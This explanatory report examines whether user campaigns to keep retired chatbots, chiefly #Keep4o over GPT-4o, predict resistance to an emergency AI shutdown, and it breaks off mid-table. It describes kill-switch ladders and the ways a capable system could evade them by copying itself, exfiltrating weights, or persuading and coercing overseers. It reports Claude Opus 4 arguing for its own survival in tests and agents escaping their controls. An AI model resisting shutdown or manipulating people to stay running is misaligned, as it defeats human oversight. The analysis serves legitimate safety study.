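# Does resistance to retiring chatbots predict resistance to an emergency AI shutdown?

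## How does retiring a chatbot differ from shutting down a dangerous AI?

AI companies regularly withdraw older chatbot models as newer ones come out. In a *product retirement* like this, the company plans the withdrawal, normally announces it in advance and offers a replacement. Most users move to the newer model, but some grieve because they have formed an *attachment*, a felt bond with a particular chatbot, model or character that makes losing it like losing someone. Some have also joined an *attachment campaign*, public action by users to keep or restore a system they are attached to. The best known is #Keep4o, which began in August 2025 when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app. OpenAI brought the model back after protests.

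An *emergency shutdown* means urgently halting an AI system because those responsible for it believe it is dangerous. Would the people who fight product retirements, or people like them, also obstruct an emergency shutdown, or would fear and official authority override their attachment? A common reassurance about AI depends on the answer.

### "We could just unplug it"

*Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) described a common reply to fears about AI, that people could switch off a system if it became dangerous. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quoted President Trump making a similar claim, that we "always have something to stop them", but also cautioned that a powerful system runs on many computers and can't be shut down by unplugging one of them.

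Most objections to the reassurance are technical like that one. The system might act too fast, conceal what it is doing, or copy itself to other machines. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers those obstacles and adds one that involves people. Once things people value depend on a system, those people have some incentive to resist its removal. The reassurance therefore depends on the assumption that everyone else would let "us" unplug the system. The post raises the question of who that "we" is but leaves it mostly open.

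People could object to a shutdown because of attachment or because of *practical dependence*, which is reliance on an AI system for work or daily tasks, with or without an emotional bond. McEachran (2026) was concerned with practical dependence in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, where he warned that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. An accountant who cannot close the month's books without a chatbot is practically dependent on it, while a widower who talks to one every evening is attached to it. The same person can be both, and a group objecting to a shutdown would probably include people with each reason.

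### What a company turns off

Every chatbot runs on a *model*, the trained system that produces its replies. A model consists largely of its *weights*, stored numbers that are adjusted during training and that, according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, define how the model behaves. Companies release models in successive versions. ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are two of the models it has run on. An *AI companion*, a chatbot character that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, typically adds a written personality and some memory of past conversations. If the company changes the underlying model, the character can keep its name and memories but talk differently, so a user can lose the companion they knew even though the app still works.

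A user's phone sends each message to a data centre, where servers holding the model's weights compute a reply and send it back. Turning off the phone therefore does not stop the model, as *Can we just pull the plug?* explains in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Somebody has to stop the servers from running it. The weights remain as files, and the company can run the same model again for as long as it keeps them.

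Turning off an AI system can be very simple for a company that controls the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, though he thought that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. Other parties can also intervene. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call those with technical control at each level, from the chips and the building up to the software, "intervention owners", and note that an owner need not be the firm that developed the system.

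Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible responses to a rogue AI as a ladder with six rungs: monitoring, cutting the system's network access and credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, forcing network firms to disconnect it, and finally cutting its grid power. Developers, cloud providers, data centre operators, network firms, utilities and the government all have a role in these responses. Users have no role, so a user attached to a chatbot could resist a shutdown only by trying to influence someone who does have one.

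Open models are the exception because their developers publish the weights. As the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses the phrase, this means the public can download the weights from the internet or get them some other way. Anyone with a copy and good enough hardware can then keep the model running, whatever its developer decides, without having to campaign for it.

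### The two events compared

| | Product retirement | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Cost, low use, a newer model | Belief that the system is dangerous |
| Urgency | Usually weeks of notice or more | Possibly minutes |
| Substitute | A newer model | Perhaps a backup or an earlier version, perhaps nothing |
| Who decides | The company | The company, or officials who order it to act |
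| Extent | One model, sometimes in one product only | Anything from one account to a whole data centre |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, if the company keeps the weights | Yes, if the weights survive, but at the risk of renewed danger |
| Might the system act to prevent it? | Some models have tried in fictional tests | Possibly, and this may be why the halt is urgent |

OpenAI's second retirement of GPT-4o fits the middle column well. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that the model would leave ChatGPT. It said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and newer models now had the personality improvements its admirers had asked for. Nothing changed for the time being in the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. Anthropic's retirement of Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 was gentler, since the model remained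 available to every paying user, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Companies retire popular models to save money. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost of keeping models available is roughly proportional to their number. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

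The entries in the emergency column come more from plans and proposals. After OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI rewrote its procedures. Scribner reported that responders who receive an alert must now pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That is too little time to notify users or hear from them.

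An emergency halt can be partial. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would have regulators consider measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on the system to an earlier version. The office of Congressman Lieu, who sponsored the bill, says the aim is to match the response to the severity of the incident. An earlier version might be enough for office staff with work to finish, but it might not comfort someone attached to the model that was stopped.

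The extent of a halt also affects who hears about it and how they interpret it, because several products can run on one model. If a business's automated agent goes wrong and the company has to stop the underlying model, people could lose a companion that runs on the same model but never did anything alarming in their own conversations. They would have to take the danger on trust, whereas users of a retired product only have to accept a business decision they may dislike. Feldgoise and colleagues define a kill switch as a means of stopping processes "believed to be contributing" to a harmful event, and users may not share that belief.

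Whether an emergency shutdown can be reversed depends partly on a choice about whether to keep the model's weights. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that there is a considerable case for keeping a retired model's weights. But he argues that if a company discovered that a model already in public use was extremely good at, say, building biological weapons, keeping them might be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider could steal them or the AI itself could smuggle them out. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, by contrast, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights, and its sponsors want records that investigators can learn from. If Haggstrom's view prevailed and the weights were deleted, users attached to the model could not have it restored.

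The last row of the table has no counterpart when ordinary products are withdrawn. Anthropic reports that, in fictional test scenarios, its Claude Opus 4 model argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, and resorted to harmful behaviour when the testers left it no other option. So even a planned retirement carries some of this risk. The stakes are higher in an emergency, and conversation may be the system's most useful tool. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. It might also appeal to its users.

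### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that resistance to retiring chatbots predicts resistance to an emergency AI shutdown has at least three meanings that are easily confused.

The claim that resistance to retiring chatbots predicts resistance to an emergency shutdown can mean three things. It can mean that the same people would object, whether they had signed petitions for GPT-4o or campaigned for another model. It can mean that anyone who objected would do so out of attachment, even if they had never joined a campaign before and cared about a different chatbot. Or it can mean that the objections would change the decision, as they did in August 2025.

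Resistance to retiring a chatbot could correctly predict who will object to an emergency shutdown but not whether their objections will change the outcome. Suppose a company runs a well-loved companion on the same model as a software agent, and one night the agent starts breaking into hospital networks. The staff on duty follow a rule like OpenAI's and stop the model within half an hour. By the next evening, everyone who signed last year's petition to save the companion has signed a new one. But the model was off before anyone could sign, and the company leaves it off because it now has to answer to hospitals and investigators.

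Business customers who never cared about a chatbot's personality might still get a halted system restarted because their work had stopped. The result would resemble August 2025, but different people would have caused it, for a different reason.

These claims need different evidence. Counting signatures, or asking petitioners what they would do in an emergency, can help identify who would object. Finding out why they object requires interviews or experiments that separate attachment from practical dependence. Neither kind of evidence shows whether a company or a government would give way, which depends on who decides, how quickly, and the consequences of giving way. Bringing back GPT-4o meant running one more model for customers who wanted it, while restoring a system that had attacked hospitals could lead to more attacks.

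### Before, during and after the halt

The timing of an objection matters as much as its strength, and a shutdown has three phases.

The period before the halt runs from the first sign of danger, or from earlier debates about whether to build a switch at all, until somebody gives the order. It can last months or minutes. People are still arguing about whether the danger is real, and, as Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley told Hall, they may have to decide with incomplete information. In the same article, Vermeer worried that shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs, which give those able to do it reasons to wait. Angry users could give them another.

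The halt itself lasts from the order until the system has stopped. During this time, the people responsible for the shutdown have to carry out the order, and public opinion matters only if it makes one of them hesitate or refuse. A user could interfere directly by running a copy of the weights or helping the system get access to computers elsewhere, but both are very different from signing a petition.

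*Restart pressure* is the demand to switch a system back on after it has been halted, and it can continue for as long as someone still has the weights. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, only the company could formally ask officials to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime, but the bill would not stop users from pressing the company to ask.

#Keep4o has campaigned on both sides of a withdrawal. In August 2025 GPT-4o had already gone when the protests began, so the users were exerting restart pressure, and it worked. In January 2026 OpenAI's notice gave them two weeks to object while the model was still running. People facing an emergency shutdown might get no such period, and many of them could first learn of the danger by finding that the chatbot no longer answered.

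## What did users do when GPT-4o was retired, and what did it change?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from the ChatGPT app without notice. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. No model since the original ChatGPT had been the default for longer, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), so many people were used to ChatGPT sounding like GPT-4o. According to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), ChatGPT would automatically reopen old conversations in the closest GPT-5 equivalent, so someone who had talked to GPT-4o for months could return to the same conversation and get replies from a different model.

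### August 2025: OpenAI reverses the removal

Published accounts disagree about how quickly OpenAI agreed to bring back GPT-4o. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) gives less than 24 hours, while Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the decision to Sunday, 10 August. Willison's post is the best guide because he updated it as events unfolded. Around noon Pacific time on 8 August, about a day after the retirement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, its cheaper paid plan. On 12 August, five days after the retirement, he announced that the model was back in the menu by default for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

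OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o for free users, who had access only to GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025). Free users attached to GPT-4o had to start paying or do without it.

The August protest that preceded OpenAI's reversal combined attachment to GPT-4o with other complaints. Platformer described some users whose work routines had broken and others who felt bereft. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. GPT-5 had also launched badly. The component that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer a question broke on the first day, and Altman admitted, in a post that Willison reproduced, that this had made the model seem "way dumber". Some commenters said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o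 Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Besides restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI responded to other complaints by doubling Plus subscribers' message limits for GPT-5 and promising to show which model was answering.

Altman's explanation included both attachment and practical dependence. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, but the mistake he admitted to was suddenly withdrawing models "that users depended on in their workflows". The reversal was probably also easy, because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for other companies through the API.

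### February 2026: the retirement goes ahead

Altman had said that OpenAI would watch how many people used the restored model before deciding how long to keep it. In late September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model from the one they had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional. In Wu's count, posts with the campaign's hashtag became more frequent again around changes like this one.

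OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Campaigners thought 15 days was far less than "plenty of notice". They also pointed to an October livestream in which, by their account, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to withdraw the model.

In the two weeks before GPT-4o was retired, users revived a petition on Change.org. It had more than 13,000 signatures by 2 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and 21,900 on 17 February, four days after the retirement, according to GovTech. When Altman appeared on a live podcast, the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described other users trying to keep the model by setting up their own version through the API, which still offered GPT-4o.

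The campaign's demands went further than they had in August. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners called for restored access, a public apology and the release of GPT-4o's weights, and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on the day of the retirement. Releasing the weights would have let people run the model without OpenAI, but only a minority wanted this. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made an explicit demand, 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights.

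OpenAI retired the model on schedule. Daily posts under the hashtag peaked around that date, above their August high, so on this measure the larger protest achieved less. But hashtag posts are a poor measure of the August protest, because much of the anger then was on Reddit, and many people who complained would never have used a hashtag about GPT-4o.

By then, users had received notice, most had moved to newer models, and OpenAI had given those models settings for warmth and enthusiasm. People who had only wanted time to adjust, or a working GPT-5, had less reason to protest. Those who still protested probably cared more about GPT-4o itself, and nothing OpenAI offered was a substitute for it. We can't tell from a single case which of these changes mattered most.

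The campaign then turned to pressing OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. In a May 2026 document addressed to the company, #Keep4o Community (2026) proposed a "legacy tier" that would let subscribers pay extra for a frozen GPT-4o with a daily usage limit. The campaigners said OpenAI had never replied to them.

The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months and won users a promise of notice and some influence over the design of its successors. The February protest won no more time. The successors did not last long either. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

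### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the closest study of the August protest. Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and recorded which of ten attitudes towards the chatbot it expressed. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, 13% practical dependence and 6% both. More than half expressed none of the ten attitudes.

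Attached users often believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai argues that this belief affected what people did. Someone who thinks of a companion as a personality made up of memories and instructions can try to recreate it on another company's service, but someone who believes it can't exist outside GPT-4o can only press OpenAI to bring the model back.

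The 13% figure for practical dependence is probably too high. Lai's category covers "personal relevance", meaning that the chatbot makes a user feel confident, validated and understood, which sounds closer to attachment. Only 55 posts, under 4%, were coded as productivity and automation. But 489 posts, or 33%, treated the chatbot as more than a tool, a larger number than Lai counted as expressing attachment. The people posting under this hashtag seem to have been more emotionally involved, and less concerned about their work, than the headline percentages suggest.

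Lai also used a computer search of the posts to study why personal grievances had turned into demands about rights. The search looked for two sets of phrases. One set described a loss of choice, from milder wording such as "without warning" to coercive wording such as "forced". The other contained the language of rights-based protest, including "rights", "consent" and "voice". Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Among the 31 most coercively worded posts, the share was 51.6%.

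The language of grief and betrayal did not follow the same pattern. It appeared in 19.3% of posts mentioning lost choice and 13.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Lai considers the results consistent with *reactance*, people's tendency to resist when a freedom is openly taken away. On this reading, users talked about their rights because GPT-4o was taken from them, whereas their sadness came from losing it at all.

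The result is weaker than it looks. In Lai's check against the researchers' own reading, the phrase search found only about a tenth of the posts they judged to mention lost choice. The published accuracy figures imply that the search flagged roughly 80 posts, while the researchers found more than 600. Most posts about lost choice therefore ended up in the comparison group. The two sets of phrases also describe similar ideas, so someone who complains that OpenAI removed a model without consent is already close to demanding a right to consent. The 51.6% figure represents only 16 of 31 posts. Lai calls that finding suggestive and treats all of these numbers as associations, not proof of cause.

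The campaign's press release was less careful, turning the risk ratio into a claim that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's data cannot support that claim because everyone in it was already posting under the hashtag. It leaves out people who disliked the change but said nothing, and people who didn't mind it. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so even the percentages partly reflect how often a few people posted. Nobody was reacting to a claim that GPT-4o was an urgent danger, so we cannot tell from the posts how their writers would have responded to one.

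Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% cited support with work, study or everyday tasks or a shared history of working together, which Wu grouped as one reason. A post could count towards two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% called for access to the model.

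These percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human reader, and has not yet checked the coding of demands. The study also doesn't independently support the campaign's statistics. The campaign's May document describes an analysis of exactly 61,846 posts from the same months, so the two almost certainly share a dataset.

Still, Lai and Wu broadly agree that attachment was the most common motive people gave, and that resentment at how OpenAI had behaved came close behind. The resentment could depend heavily on the circumstances, because in an emergency shutdown the company would have a much better excuse for acting without warning.

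### How many people wanted GPT-4o?

OpenAI said that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption may be low, since Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of a number that large, the figure would be about 700,000.

The percentage is also misleading because it counts everyone on the free plan, which most ChatGPT users had and which did not offer GPT-4o. The campaign complained that OpenAI had used hundreds of millions of ineligible people to make the paying minority look smaller. To illustrate with an invented proportion, if one user in twenty had a paid plan that offered the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. The campaign also argued that automatic switching had driven people away from GPT-4o before OpenAI counted them. Both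 objections have some merit, but on any plausible share of paying users, a large majority of those who could have chosen GPT-4o on a given day chose something else.

| Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing GPT-4o each day, early 2026 | About 100,000, possibly several times more | Estimates from OpenAI's 0.1% |
| Petition signatures, 17 February 2026 | 21,900 | GovTech |
| Accounts posting with the hashtag on X, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 | Wu |
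| Accounts posting with it in English, 6 to 14 August 2025 | 381 | Lai |

The petition had about one signature for every five daily users on the lower estimate of their number, and about one for every thirty on the higher estimate. The comparison is loose because anyone could sign, including free users who had lost the model in August and people who had never used it. Some signatures may also be old, since GovTech traced the petition to the first removal and PiunikaWeb traced it to April 2025, months earlier. Signing takes a few seconds, so a signature is weak evidence that somebody would do anything more demanding.

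Judging by the numbers, organised protesters appear to have been a small share of GPT-4o's daily users, who were themselves a very small share of ChatGPT's users. A group that size can still send a company many complaints. Many other users supported them in August 2025, but most no longer did by February 2026.

### Did safety reasons persuade anyone?

OpenAI could have defended the August removal on safety grounds. In the spring of 2025, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model "overly flattering or agreeable" (Fortune, 2025). Shortly before GPT-5 came out, it acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It restored the model anyway, which is a small piece of evidence that a company will put a model with known safety problems back into use when enough customers complain. But OpenAI regarded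 those problems as flaws to manage, and had never suggested that running GPT-4o for another six months would be an emergency.

By February 2026, OpenAI also faced lawsuits alleging that using GPT-4o had harmed people. razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o* linked the retirement to those lawsuits and to a wish to reduce risk. That may be right, but OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither. Users therefore never had to weigh their attachment against an official statement that GPT-4o was too dangerous to run, so the protest doesn't show whether they would still have objected after such a warning.

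Users did hear safety arguments from other sources, and the organised campaign rejected them. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Campaigners saw the post as cruelty to a distressed user, as most people would. In a press release, they called OpenAI's talk of safety a shield for a business decision. They cited their own survey of 604 people, in which 79% of those using the model as an accessibility aid said automatic switching had made it harder or impossible to use. They asked for a "Safety Waiver" that would let users opt out.

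The campaign's survey probably attracted people who already felt strongly, so the 79% should not be generalised to all users. But hostility to switching was common among protesters. In Wu's data, 21% of the posts that made a demand wanted OpenAI to stop or undo changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing and safety mechanisms. These users were resisting a measure that OpenAI had introduced to protect them. They thought the company was wrong about the danger, which was mostly to themselves. A warning that a system was attacking other people would be harder to dismiss as condescension. Platformer's columnist wanted companies to give users several months' notice, except in cases with a "risk of catastrophic harm".

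Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the protesters' common complaint that the newer models had less empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotional conversations, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. These users included a grieving person, a teenager looking for an AI friend and a lonely retiree growing dependent on the chatbot. Keeman and Keeman ran every conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

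GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis, scoring 9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41, and the gap was far wider at certain moments. When a 17-year-old described harming themselves, GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. With a lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth exchange. However, GPT-4o was less likely to give advice that should have come from a professional (9.70 against 9.28).

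The test has serious limits. The scoring tool belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded, and nobody has yet validated it against human experts. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the models that paying users got in place of GPT-4o. More importantly, ten scripted messages cannot reproduce a relationship that developed over months. People may have missed GPT-4o's humour, phrasing or familiarity and called that empathy for lack of a better word, so an equal score does not prove that they imagined the difference.

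The crisis results matter more for a shutdown, because users might have to accept that a model is dangerous without seeing the danger themselves. Someone who has had a hundred comforting conversations with a model has almost no evidence about how it treats a suicidal teenager. Keeman and Keeman add that someone in crisis is poorly placed to notice when the chatbot fails to recognize it.

### Other updates, other protests

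Users of Replika, an AI companion app, had grieved similarly in February 2023, when its owner removed the characters' erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

De Freitas and his colleagues have since compared that update with the arrival of GPT-5, as Boles (2026) reported in *Chatbot attachment issues*. They classified 54,861 posts from the two products' Reddit forums, covering the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss increased on both. Of the posts describing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika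 forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Some of the rise in negative posts about ChatGPT must have come from GPT-5's faults and the missing model menu. The posts about loss are better evidence of attachment. In them, users of both products described a chatbot that was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas noted that the team measured language and made no clinical assessments. He also expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than the average user.

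The Replika case is useful because a public authority's safety concerns lay behind the change, and the reaction was the stronger of the two. Official involvement may not explain the difference. Replika's users had joined an app built for intimacy, and the change also affected adults outside Italy, who may have thought a worry about Italian children was irrelevant to them. But the regulator's involvement clearly didn't stop people from grieving. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that rules protecting vulnerable users will end more of these relationships, as new rules did in China in 2026.

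Advance notice does not prevent mourning either. On 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-4o disappeared, about 200 people attended a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, a family of Anthropic models. Anthropic had given two months' warning before switching off three of the models. According to Platformer, the evening ended with a mock ritual to bring Claude 3 back to life.

Later protests have involved features as well as models. In November 2026, users complained on Reddit and X about OpenAI's plan to end ChatGPT's Standard and Advanced voice modes on 11 December and keep only the newer Live mode. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* described the objectors as a small but very vocal group of ChatGPT users. OpenAI defended the plan much as it had defended retiring GPT-4o, by saying that nearly everyone was already using the replacement.

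## Why do some expect user attachment to obstruct a shutdown?

People who expect attached users to obstruct an emergency shutdown have to argue indirectly, because none of the protests over GPT-4o, Replika or ChatGPT's voice modes concerned a system that its owner was trying to stop in an emergency. Some point to how quickly attachment to GPT-4o turned into protest. Others expect many people to decide that AI systems are conscious and deserve protection. A third argument is that reactance could make people angrier the more abruptly they lose something.

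### Does attachment close the window for intervention?

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that companies and regulators have a limited "governance window" in which they can still change how an AI system behaves. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who are attached to a model experience its removal, or a forced change to it, as losing a companion.
2. They protest, which makes the change politically or commercially costly.
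3. Attachment grows as people use the model for longer and more people use it.
4. So the longer a company or regulator waits, the harder it becomes to intervene, even for safety reasons.

Naito's evidence is 150 public posts about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, which he collected on 8 and 9 August 2025, in the first 48 hours after the removal. He put each of the 74 Japanese and 76 English posts into one of six categories. More than 90% came from X. Attachment was the main theme of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of how OpenAI runs its service. Naito explains the gap with a psychological theory that people in East Asian cultures define themselves more through their relationships than people in Western cultures do.

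The coding is less reliable than it looks. The second coder was GPT-5-Thinking, a version of the model that many of the users were complaining about. Naito reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, but he also reports 27 disagreements in 150 posts, which would put kappa nearer 0.7. He placed ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which probably raised the attachment figures in both languages. Still, the odds that a post expressed attachment were almost six times as high in Japanese as in English (95% confidence interval 2.86 to 12.09), and coding errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the difference is real, English-only studies like Lai's miss some of the most attached users, and a worldwide shutdown would cause much more grief in some countries than in others.

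The posts support the first premise and perhaps part of the second. They can't show that the window for action narrows, because Naito collected them all within two days and did not measure how freely OpenAI or any regulator could act before or after. The study also did not address a dangerous system.

Naito compares GPT-4o with three earlier cases. Two of them involved safety measures: filters added to the image generator Stable Diffusion and restrictions placed on the chatbot Replika in 2023. He finds that the reaction was worse where users were attached and the change was hard to reverse. But he rated attachment as "high" or "low" using his own judgement.

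Later events count against the strongest version of Naito's conclusion. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, even though its remaining users had had another six months to grow attached to it. A weaker version of the conclusion is still plausible, because a company that remembers August 2025 might put off a moderate safety change that it would otherwise make. Naito recommends gradual rollouts and a short period in which the old and new models are both available. That advice suits moderate changes, but staff can't follow it when they have half an hour to stop a system.

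### What if people think the system is conscious?

People can be attached to a chatbot without believing it is conscious, and vice versa. But attached users who also believe it is conscious can object that shutting it down would kill it, not just that they would miss it.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and his PhD student Eric Elmoznino consider where that belief could lead in "Illusions of AI consciousness", a 2025 article in *Science*. As quoted at length in *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, their argument about shutdown is:

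1. Much of the public, and many scientists, may come to believe that AI systems are conscious.
2. A society that believes this may give the systems rights, including a right to survive.
3. Human safety might one day require shutting down a whole class of systems.
4. If those systems have a right to survive, "the room to maneuver in compliance with law may be limited".

They compare an AI shutdown to nuclear disarmament, which is complicated even though nobody thinks bombs have a right to be maintained. They also worry that people will give AI systems the goal of self-preservation that living things have. A sufficiently intelligent system with that goal could try to control humans so that they could never turn it off. The system itself would then obstruct a shutdown, whatever the public thought.

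Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI makes a similar prediction, but his argument is more closely related to attachment. *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025), published on 19 August 2025, a week after GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT, argues that developers could build a system that behaves in every way as if it were conscious, using existing technology and some that would mature within two or three years. The system would remember its users, have an emotionally persuasive personality, and give a consistent account of what it had felt and wanted. Suleyman asks readers to imagine that they have had such a system for some time, and then asks, "How would it feel to delete it?"

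Suleyman thinks the system would have no inner experience. But nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, so critics could not refute a claim that it suffers. He concludes that some users will want the law to protect these systems, perhaps with a right to stay switched on. "They will be moved to defend their AIs and campaign on their behalf," he writes. He calls his ideas highly speculative and expects few people to hold this belief at first. He does not discuss an emergency. The campaign he describes is for a general change in the law, which would affect a shutdown only if it were made beforehand.

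#Keep4o supports Suleyman's prediction that people will campaign, but its members mostly demanded rights for themselves. The rights in the posts that Lai studied were the users' own. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, and called it a basic right. OpenAI could have met that demand with a longer menu of models. A demand that GPT-4o must never be switched off, for GPT-4o's own sake, would have been much harder to satisfy.

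The step from believing that a system is conscious to giving it rights is the weakest in both arguments. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think people are bad at granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) gives the example of factory farming, which is legal and common although many animals can suffer. But people who eat pork often love their dogs, and a companion chatbot is more like a pet than a farm animal. So attachment might motivate people to grant rights when belief in consciousness alone would not, at least to the particular systems they live with.

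The belief could also frighten people. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Someone who decides that a system really wants to stay on may feel sorry for it but also want a more reliable way to shut it down.

Even if a legislature granted AI systems a right to survive, it could still allow emergency shutdowns. The post on Bengio and Elmoznino's article points out that people who threaten others still have rights, and that our response to them must be proportionate. We may defend ourselves against an attacker or confine someone with a dangerous infection, but we may not kill a person over a minor threat. Stopping an AI system while keeping its weights looks more like confinement than killing, so a law could prohibit deletion and still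 let officials stop a dangerous system at once.

Lawyers can argue for months about whether a response was proportionate, so the law would have to be drafted to keep the system off in the meantime, as the *AI Kill Switch Act* would do when a company contests an order.

The same post raises a moral objection that neither Suleyman's essay nor Bengio and Elmoznino's warning about shutdown answers. If some future systems are conscious and have interests comparable to ours, refusing them any protection could be a serious wrong. The post still supports Bengio and Elmoznino's view that developers should build AI that seems and functions more like a tool. Suleyman wants much the same, and suggests that designers interrupt the illusion from time to time to remind users what they are talking to.

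### Could AI rights make conflict less likely?

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving artificial general intelligence (AGI) some legal rights would make humans safer. AGI here means systems at least as smart as humans that can carry out long plans of their own, and Salib and Goldstein assume that some of these systems will have goals their makers did not want. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner can turn it off or reprogram it whenever a better-behaved replacement would be more valuable, and a system that foresees this has a reason to act before the owner does.

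They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An "attack" by humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The numbers are arbitrary and only their order matters:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
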